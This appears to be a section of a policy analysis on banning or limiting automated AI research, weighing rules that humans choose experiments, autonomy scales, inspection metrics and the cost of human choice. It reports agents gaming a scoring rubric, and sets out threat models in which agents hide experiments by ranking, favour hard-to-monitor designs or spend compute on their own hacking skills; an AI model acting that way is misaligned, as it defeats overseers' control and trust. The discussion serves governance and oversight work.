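In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus too much attention on the computer and too little on how it works with its operator. Levels also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when the division of work may change from minute to minute. The same problem arises with research agents, because a researcher may choose every experiment on Monday and leave the agents alone from Friday evening. A monthly average of the agents' autonomy would hide both facts.

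In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues counted among the myths that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning. They distinguished the ability to manage without help from freedom from outside control, and a machine can have either without the other. They also rejected the idea that a machine simply replaces the person who used to do a job, because automation changes the work that remains. A scale that records which tasks the agents took over captures little of the new work of supervising them.

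Kaber, who had run experiments on levels of automation, questioned whether the models were useful to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed. They wrote that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. Legislators should therefore be wary of assuming that correlations found in the laboratory will hold in an AI company.

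In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach he had helped create, arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The four-function model already addresses part of the complaint about a single dimension.

Another reply to the critics is that they were mostly addressing engineers. An engineer designing a cockpit can work out each interaction in detail without levels, but legislators have to draw a line somewhere and can accept a cruder category. J3016 shows that such categories can be usable when they assign duties. The criticisms therefore apply most strongly to a company-wide ban on, say, "level 4 research automation", and less to a rule about one decision, such as who picks the next experiment, that is checked against records over time.

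Liu and colleagues offer another way to keep an average from hiding a high score. They score an AI system on twelve dimensions of risk and place it in the highest tier if it gets the top score on any one of them. Applying this rule to the four functions would put company B in the highest tier, but also company A and any agent that only collects test results on its own. A ban would therefore have to depend on the deciding function alone.

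### What an agent can do and what it may do

Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between managing without help and being free of control has since become a way to govern AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's ability and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

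They illustrate this with one agent whose model, tools and capability stay the same across five user roles. Its single request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan and they divide the tasks. As a consultant, she gives advice and can pause the agent, but the agent leads. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it needs a decision in specified risky situations. As an observer, she can only monitor it.

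A ban that used this scale would have to specify a human user, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. Otherwise, an agent could be rated at the lowest level, with its user directing every step, even though no person was involved.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a review procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, which caps the autonomy it may have. They then set its allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5, according to the risk, whether its actions can be undone, and who is accountable for them. At A3 the agent acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual actions. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee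 who can do a job alone but still needs permission.

Whether an action can be undone depends on when someone catches it. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to a shared codebase as reversible. A new text filter is reversible in the same sense until the large training run begins, after which undoing it may mean training again.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, rather than as what its developer permits. A very capable agent that a company tightly restricts is therefore highly autonomous by their definition but not by Feng and colleagues'. If a statute used the word without defining it, a court would have to choose between the two.

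A ban could limit capability, as the Beijing statement does if read literally. Outside testers could then check compliance without seeing the company's projects, and the company couldn't evade the limit by changing a setting. But much the same capability makes an agent useful for ordinary software work, and test results would depend on the tools and computing power the testers supplied.

A ban based on permissions would restrict only what a company lets its agents do. It would be harder to enforce, because a company can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon and written permissions may differ from practice. For example, the rules may give researchers an hour to veto each experiment, but the researchers may never do so. The experiment-choice and loop-closure tests both concern practice, so an inspector would need records of actual decisions as well as the company's rules.

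Regulators can also combine the two approaches, as ExxonMobil's procedure does. A capability test would determine which companies need inspection, and limits on permission would apply to those that do. The test might not spare inspectors much work at the leading laboratories, because Zheng and colleagues already place advanced coding agents at C4, able to plan and complete open-ended work from a goal.

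## Humans choosing the experiments as the test

The experiment-choice test requires humans to choose the experiments, but "choose" and "experiment" each have several meanings. The same laboratory can pass or fail depending on which meanings a law adopts.

### Four acts and four levels

Choosing an experiment can involve four acts: proposing it, ranking it against others, selecting it to run, and vetoing it before it starts. A researcher working alone does all four herself. When she works with agents, she can delegate some of them, so a law has to state which acts a person must perform.

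Requiring people to select the experiments is closest to the ordinary meaning of "choose", since nothing runs until a person has picked it. If people had to propose the experiments, a researcher couldn't use a chatbot's good idea, even if she thought it through and tested it herself. If people only needed a chance to veto, agents could propose, rank and start every run while the researcher slept.

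The word "experiment" can be read just as broadly or narrowly. Suppose the researcher with the text filter asks agents to find out whether keeping forum threads makes a small model better at programming. The agents train 200 small models, each with 30 settings.

| Level | In the filter job | Decisions | Who selects | Result if people must select at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Make the model better at programming | 1 | The company's managers | Pass |
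| Question | Does keeping forum threads help? | 1 | The researcher | Pass |
| Single run | Train one small model on text filtered at a given cutoff | 200 | The agents | Fail |
| Setting of a run | The cutoff, or the size of each adjustment to the weights | 6,000 | The agents, or the software's defaults | Fail |

Two of these levels are of little use to a legislator. If the law required people to choose only the direction of the research, a lab could comply by having one manager set a goal once a year. The law would prohibit ordinary automated hyperparameter tuning if it required people to choose every setting.

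The test could still require a person to choose either the question or each single run. Choosing every run is far more work. At five minutes each, 200 selections take almost 17 hours. Choosing the question takes one decision, but almost any goal can be phrased as a question. "What would make the model better at programming?" leaves the agents to decide what to change. A drafter could prevent this by requiring a person to name both what the experiment changes and what it measures, as in "Does keeping forum threads help with programming?"

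### An agent that experiments overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program for automated research. In *autoresearch* (2026), an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks one score, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and starts again. It may alter anything in the training file, including the model's architecture. A person writes the instructions in plain English and reads the log in the morning.

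Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. At the rate Karpathy describes, about 12 experiments an hour, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours, not 48. Perhaps "two days" is a round number, or he used more than one processor.

Karpathy passes this test if people need only choose the direction of the research. He fails if they must select each run, because the agent selected all 700. He also fails if a person must choose the question by naming what the experiment changes, because he decided only how results would be scored and left the rest to the agent.

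His instructions still had a large effect on the research. On Hacker News, a commenter who appears to be Karpathy describes telling the agent to look at a related project for inspiration. It came back with new architectural components as well as the usual tuning, and some of the components helped. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. His choice of where the agent should look for ideas changed the kind of experiment it ran, though he didn't choose any of the individual runs.

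Other commenters objected that most of the agent's changes amounted to hyperparameter tuning, which older statistical methods do faster. Critics quoted by Kahn compared the agent to AutoML, the automated searches that companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the agent may adjust a batch size in one run and write a new component in the next. A law that exempted tuning would therefore have to classify each run, not just the tool.

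Kahn points out that this isn't quite self-improvement, because the agent works on a much smaller model than itself. But Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do the same at scale. Swarms of agents would tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". A legislator might allow this for small runs and require humans to choose the experiments above a certain size, but the agents would then decide which ideas reached that size.

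### Ranked lists and silence

Suppose agents draw up 100 proposals, rank them and show the researcher the top ten, from which she picks three. The company passes the test because she selected every experiment. But an agent could prevent a particular experiment by ranking it below the top ten, where she wouldn't see it.

If she always picks the top three, the same experiments would run without her. She may still be choosing, though, and agree with the ranking because it is good. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments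 when the human choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But if models come to choose better in ordinary cases too, a conscientious researcher will agree with the list most of the time.

People who review an AI system's recommendations often defer to them. To tell whether researchers agree with the agents or are deferring to them, an inspector could have the researchers rank a sample of proposals before they see the agents' ranking. The sample would need to include some proposals the agents left off their list.

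A company may instead let agents start each run unless someone objects. This passes the test only if being able to veto a run counts as choosing it. How much the veto matters depends on how fast the agents start runs. Commenters on Hacker News discussed a version of Karpathy's program with 16 processors, in which the agent ran 12 experiments in one five-minute wave, a rate of 144 an hour. A researcher who spends two minutes on each proposal can review 30 an hour, about a fifth of them, and she can't veto runs that start while she is asleep.

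She also can't use a veto to start a good experiment that no agent has proposed, only to stop a bad one.

### The weak-supervision project

In Anthropic's project on weak models supervising stronger ones, agents designed every experiment, but the case is harder to classify because people chose the problem as well as providing a score. Anthropic says two researchers first spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work. The agents then worked for five more days. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took part, each with its own workspace, access to a shared forum and a deliberately vague starting direction.

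Anthropic concluded that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". Pistillo and colleagues quote the same sentence as an early sign that agents are taking over decisions. They read it this way because they define direction-setting as deciding both which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. In this project, people still helped decide the questions but no longer chose the experiments. If a statute required "human direction-setting", a court would have to decide whether Anthropic had complied.

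The scoring rubric needed as much attention as the experiments. Anthropic's technical account reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. It also says the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, because agents need a score they can improve without overfitting to it. If that is right, a person who writes a good rubric may direct the work more than one who approves a hundred runs. A law could therefore treat choosing the metric as part of choosing the question.

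### Does choosing keep people in control?

The argument for the test is that whoever chooses the experiments steers the research, that whoever steers the research controls the resulting models, and that humans losing that control is the harm a ban should prevent.

Choosing experiments probably steers research. Pistillo and colleagues write that if agents with unwanted goals set the agenda, they could favour model designs that are hard to monitor, approve safety experiments that waste resources, or spend computing power on improving their own hacking skills. A reviewer looking for faulty code might find none, because the harm would come from the agents' choice of experiments.

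On the other side, Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the available resources largely determine how fast research advances, regardless of who chooses the experiments. But this argument is mainly about pace. Someone still has to decide which faults to fix, and they may fix one that slows the model down before one that makes it harder to supervise.

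How much an individual run matters depends on what the metric doesn't measure. When the metric is fixed, selecting runs mostly affects how quickly the search finds a high-scoring model. But two models with equal scores can still differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to monitor. A Hacker News commenter gave the simpler example of a change that may help during a five-minute run but limit the model in a long one. Agents that select the runs therefore keep some influence over the result, though less than whoever chose the question and the metric.

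The step from steering to control is the weakest in the argument. Choosing the experiments can help people keep control, but it doesn't guarantee control and isn't the only way to keep it. A flaw can still enter through AI-written training material, and people who leave the experiments to agents can still check what goes into a large run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a person who picks from proposals she doesn't understand isn't exercising oversight.

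Whether losing control is itself a harm depends on the agents. Chan and colleagues focus on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If agents made fewer errors than people, research might need less oversight, and letting agents choose the experiments could be harmless. Pistillo and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can yet tell when this is true. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

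This makes the test a reasonable precaution against the control harm for as long as nobody can verify what agents are trying to do.

### What an inspector could measure

Company-wide automation figures would barely change when a company failed the test. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of its work. If agents took over all of it, the automated share of the company's research would rise by less than ten percentage points. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that automating the last human bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the metrics. An inspector therefore needs to measure directly whether humans still choose the experiments.

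One candidate measure is the automation level (AL) of each kind of task, together with the flag that Pistillo and colleagues propose for wholly AI-led lines of research. The flag doesn't quite match the experiment-choice test, because a company could let agents choose every experiment and avoid the flag by having a person write the summary memo. The automation level for choosing the next experiment is closer to the test, but a company could report AL3 on the grounds that a researcher makes the final decision, even if she only accepts the agents' suggestion.

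Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the computing power that agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. In their comparison, an agent assigned to make code run faster on AI chips can make only operational decisions, while an automated researcher that can design new model architectures could affect how a successor is trained and evaluated. Computing power matters because ideas are of little use without the means to test them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today.

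This measure is practical because companies already track what runs on their clusters, and computing power is easier to check than a judgement about who led a task. It also separates small projects from large ones. Karpathy's 700 five-minute runs add up to about 58 hours on a single processor. A regulator could reasonably ignore that, but not an agent free to spend the same time on ten thousand processors.

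A company could report no discretionary computing power if a manager approved one large block each quarter "for filter research" and agents divided it up. To prevent this, the rule could count computing power as discretionary unless a person chose the specific question or run it was used for. The limit also has to cover groups of agents that can coordinate, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, a company could give each of a thousand agents a small amount and let them pool it.

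Logs of who originated each run would be the most direct evidence. Each entry could record who proposed the run, who selected it and when, and which alternatives that person saw. Some of this information is already saved. According to Garry's List, Karpathy's agent stores its improvements as a series of changes in a version-control system, which programmers use to track edits. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a cluster by its purpose, and a similar label could record the job's origin.

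A researcher could evade such a log by submitting an agent's plan under her own name. The inspector could compare entries with the agents' transcripts, or look for implausible timing, such as sixty selections in ten minutes. Even honest entries can be unclear, because a researcher's idea may work only after an agent alters it, as one researcher at OpenAI described, and then neither is the sole originator. The log could name both, but the law would then have to rely on who selected the run.

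Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects. Five are relevant to who makes the choices, though the group did not design any of them to enforce a ban.

| Metric | What it would show | How a company could look compliant without real human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Whether AI generated the options, or staff adopted its recommendation without significant modification | Staff make a token change to each recommendation, or play down AI's part |
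| Researchers' time | Hours spent designing experiments, and hours spent reviewing AI output | Researchers keep experiment plans open on their screens while agents decide |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to running agents inside the company | The company books the agents' work under another heading |
| Capital share of spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | The company hires more staff, which lowers the percentage, but leaves the choices to agents |
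| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | The list requires approval, and staff grant it without reading |

The capital share is the easiest of the five to collect, since companies already keep the accounts, but it is almost useless as a measure of human choice. A company that spends $400 million on computing and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it adds a $500 million training run, the share rises to 90%, even if people choose the same number of experiments.

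The survey comes much closer to the test. Staff would fill it in whenever they made a decision such as launching a large run, setting the research agenda or dividing computing power between teams. They would rate how crucial AI had been and describe how they had overseen it. Chan and colleagues consider the survey's feasibility only low to moderate, because companies would first have to define which decisions count, and warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role. The survey also covers only high-stakes decisions, so thousands of small runs could go ahead without anyone filling it in.

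An inspector could draw fifty of those runs at random from the logs and interview the people recorded as having selected them, asking what they expected to learn and which alternatives they turned down. Staff could prepare for the interviews, and an agent could write their answers, but they wouldn't know in advance which runs the inspector would pick. A researcher would probably remember why she selected three experiments that week, but would have to look up her reasons if she had approved three hundred.

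## How much human choice of experiments slows research

Requiring people to choose the experiments slows AI research only if choosing takes up a substantial share of the research time. That share is small today for long experiments, but it grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work.

### One research cycle

Suppose one experiment with the text filter takes ten days: one to choose it, three to write the code, five to run it and one to analyse the result. If agents make coding and analysis ten times faster, those four days shrink to 0.4. Choosing and running the experiment still take six days, so the whole cycle takes 6.4 days and is only about 1.6 times faster.

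Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. Let a job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that becomes s times faster. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.4 and s is 10, which gives 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the speed-up couldn't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because choosing and running experiments would still take six days.

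If people take h days to choose each experiment and everything else takes r days, a company that lets an instant and equally good AI system choose instead shortens the cycle from h + r days to r days. Its research then runs 1 + h/r times as fast.

| Days | At first | Coding and analysis ten times faster | Running ten times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
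| Running | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Analysing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Total without human choice | 9 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Gain from removing human choice | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

The researcher spends one day choosing the experiment in every column, but that day is a tenth of the first cycle and more than half of the last. As long as she takes a day to choose each experiment, a cycle can't take less than a day, however good the agents become.

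The scenario in the last column may not happen for some time, because running experiments is harder to speed up than coding them. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. A company could also shorten its runs by using more chips or smaller models. Or it could use the savings to run larger experiments, in which case running would still take five days.

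The day spent choosing experiments is also partly due to office routine. It might consist of an hour's thought and a wait for the next team meeting, and a company could shorten the wait without handing any of the work to AI.

### Choosing many experiments at once

The researcher can reduce the delay by choosing several experiments in one sitting. In the fast cycle, agents need 0.9 days per experiment. If she picks ten in a day and the agents work through them in sequence, nine days of work follow each day of choosing. Removing her would then speed up research by a factor of only 1.1, compared with 2.1 when she picks one at a time. The factor is 1 + h/(kr), where h is the time she spends choosing in each sitting, k is the number of experiments she picks, and r is the time agents need per experiment.

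This works only if the experiments run one after another on the same hardware. With ten times the computing power, the agents could run all ten at once and finish in 0.9 days. The round would again take 1.9 days, and removing her would again cut it by more than half. The company would learn more per round, but its agents would spend as much time waiting for her as before.

She could also choose the next batch while the current one runs. If choosing takes less time than running, the hardware is never idle and her choice causes no delay, but she has to choose without the current batch's results.

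Choosing experiments before seeing any results can mean running many more of them. Suppose a researcher wants the strictest filter cutoff that doesn't harm the model, and she has seven candidates. Testing the middle one first rules out about half of them, and she can find the answer with three experiments in sequence. If she has to choose all the experiments in advance, she needs seven. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes the general point that serial and parallel computing are not interchangeable, because more time lets a researcher learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only let her run more experiments at once.

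A law could avoid this waste by requiring her to choose the question and letting agents choose the individual runs. She would ask the agents to find the strictest cutoff that does no harm, and they would use each result to decide which cutoff to test next. One human decision can then cover hundreds of runs with little delay. A law that required her to select every run would push companies towards large batches and less efficient searches.

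### Agents waiting for people

The best evidence that people already delay agents comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck for agents' output. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the study that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The article's short summary describes the 80% as a share of delays, which would mean less waiting. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also says that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits the elapsed-time figure.

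A session that waits 80% of the time would, by Amdahl's law, finish in a fifth of the time if it never had to wait. Anthropic's research wouldn't necessarily go five times faster, because employees run many sessions at once and may be answering one while another waits. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports 19 agent hours for every human hour in the company's research organisations, compared with about six across the whole company. A waiting session also leaves chips free for other work. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

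The 80% also covers every kind of human input. An agent may be waiting for permission to use a tool, for clarification of a request, for somebody to read a result, or for somebody to choose the next experiment. The 80% doesn't measure how common that last kind of wait is. A company subject to the experiment-choice test could still use automation to eliminate the other kinds.

Some of the waiting also occurs because requests are poorly prioritized. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. An important decision can therefore wait behind a dozen trivial ones. Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

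A rule that required a person to check AI agents' work would slow research far more than one that only required a person to choose the experiments. Hochstein reports the study's estimate that a person in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output, at 250 words a minute. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it. That person could still choose experiments from a page of proposals and a table of results, but couldn't check most of the work behind them.

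Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and it describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The experiment-choice test would allow a company to automate code review completely. As a company removes delays like this one, human choice of experiments takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

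### Whether people choose better

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that AI chooses experiments as well as people do. If its choices are worse, a company that removes the researcher may finish each cycle sooner but need more cycles to make the same progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured this for 20 AI models on eight research tasks, including selecting training text and fine-tuning models. The model under test described an experiment in words, a coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), and the model read the report and designed the next experiment. The coding agent always ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

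For comparison, 24 human experts used the same coding agent under the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

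The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that the model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The older Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly level with the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

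Applying these multipliers to the running time in the ten-day cycle changes the gain from removing human choice. For example, a multiplier of 2.3 cuts five days of running to 2.2. Including coding and analysis, the cycle then takes 2.6 days instead of 6.4, which is 2.5 times faster.

| Compute multiplier of the AI's choices | Gain with five-day runs | Gain with half-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 times | 1.4 times |
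| 0.84 (Opus 4.8) | 1.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 (the best expert) | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 2.3 (Opus 5.5) | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |

With five-day runs, a company gains nothing by letting Opus 4.8 choose the experiments, because the extra experiments take up the day that this saves. When runs are short, even an AI system half as efficient as the expert is worth using.

A company can comply with a human-choice rule without giving up all of the gain at 2.3, because the researcher may select whatever the model recommends. The rule then adds only the day she takes to choose, and removing her would make research about 1.4 times faster instead of 2.5 times. But she would be adding very little judgement of her own, so the rule gives people the least control when it slows research the least.

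The multipliers probably overstate how well AI does ordinary research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem with a fast and reliable score, so they didn't test whether the models can pick problems worth solving. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for that drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. If Opus 5.5's multiplier also halved, it would be about level with the experts.

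The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 submissions from AI models or in the experts' submissions.

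Anthropic's comparison of next steps, in which its best model beat the researcher 64% of the time, covered only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic reports in a footnote that when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results can't be combined into one score because nobody knows how often researchers take detours. If the best model wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% elsewhere, detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all moments for it to win half the time overall. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers. The model might still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could recognise when its advice was better than her own plan.

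The evidence against AI judgement is strongest where research has no clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for chips, and web access for each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

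The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Most of the failures were in deciding what to do next. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out weaknesses in the research design, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

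Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. They hadn't yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 took part in both studies. It chose experiments about as well as the best experts when it had a fixed problem and a score, but failed when it had to decide what would count as an answer. A rule requiring humans to choose experiments would therefore slow work of the first kind, such as tuning a filter. On open questions, a researcher's time is probably well spent choosing experiments, and most companies would have her do it even if no law required it.

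### Computing power as the limit

A rival view is that computing power is the main limit on AI research. Companies have more ideas than they can test, so choosing experiments faster only lengthens the queue. Anthropic expects that once AI systems can build their own successors, the pace of research will depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly those systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

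Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. They inferred it from how much the companies changed their mix of the two when the relative price changed. If the elasticity is above 1, more research labour can largely make up for scarce computing power. Below 1, a shortage of either limits how much the other can add, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

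The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor depended on how computing power was measured. Measuring it directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, so the two inputs were good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the measure was how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, but the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive.

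Both estimates are uncertain because they use only 27 yearly observations and because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio varied much.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled how much human choice of experiments slows research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress, but leaves it out of its model. Jaffe and Sherburn discuss a 2026 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that AI's reported help to researchers was still too weak to make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work.

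The reply to the rival view is that better choices of experiments save computing power. A company that can run only ten experiments gains a lot from picking the right ten. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that, at the rate since December 2025, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of general AI capability yields about 16% more from the same computing power for experiments, through better choices alone. They assume that the trend on their small tasks also holds at the largest laboratories, which is unproven.

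They also tested two ways in which thinking might replace experiments. In the first test, they asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models have now closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the best forecast that random variation allows. In the second, they made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

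If computing power limits the pace of research, a rule that humans must choose the experiments causes almost no delay. The cluster is always busy, so the researcher only has to add experiments to the queue before it runs out. The rule can then slow research only if she picks worse experiments than the model would. Otherwise, its value would lie in keeping people in control.

### When a human-choice rule would slow progress

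How much a rule slows research depends mostly on how long the experiments run and how many each decision covers. The table is based on the assumption that AI and people choose experiments equally well.

| Experiments | Human choice | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 60 days | One day for the run | 1.02 times |
| Any length, on a cluster with a full queue | The next experiments, while others run | None |
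| Five-day runs | One day for each | 1.2 times |
| Half-day runs in sequence | One day for ten of them | 1.1 times |
| Half-day runs | One day for each | 2.1 times |
| Five-minute runs | Two minutes before each, in a 40-hour week | 5.9 times |

The last row describes a program like Karpathy's under a strict rule that a person must approve each run as it comes up. The program completes 2,016 runs in a week when left alone but about 343 under the rule, mainly because it stops whenever the approver goes home. A company could reduce the slowdown to a factor of 1.4 by hiring people to approve runs around the clock.

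Having an expert choose each small experiment would cost far more than running it. Jaffe and Sherburn put an expert's time at $119 an hour and an H100 at $2.50. Two minutes of the expert's attention therefore cost about $4, while a five-minute run on one H100 costs 21 cents. By contrast, a five-day run on a thousand H100s costs $300,000, and eight hours of an expert's time to choose the experiment adds less than $1,000.

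A rule covering every run would therefore burden small experiments most, and companies would respond by choosing experiments in larger batches or running fewer, longer ones. For experiments as long as those in the ten-day cycle, the rule would probably slow progress by between nothing and a factor of two. The slowdown could be greater if models chose experiments much better than people did and people ignored their advice. If the rule covered only large training runs, a day of human choice before each would slow progress by about 2%, so a legislator would need to justify the rule by the control it preserves.

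## Fast self-improvement with humans still in charge

A rule that people must choose every experiment makes AI research slower than it would otherwise be, but research can still speed up from year to year. If better agents would make research six times as fast without the rule, and the rule halves that speed, research is still three times as fast as before.

Self-improvement could be fast even with humans in charge, which is a serious objection to both tests for anyone worried mainly about speed. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that this can happen. OpenAI's *Building Standards for the Next Phase of AI* acknowledges that self-improvement can occur while people remain involved,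 and in one scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people still set the direction of research while the gains compound.

### When gains compound

Suppose a company improves its model by one point on some index of capability. The better model helps with the research, and as a result the company gains a further g points that it wouldn't otherwise have made. Those g points help in turn and yield g × g more, so:

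total gain = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

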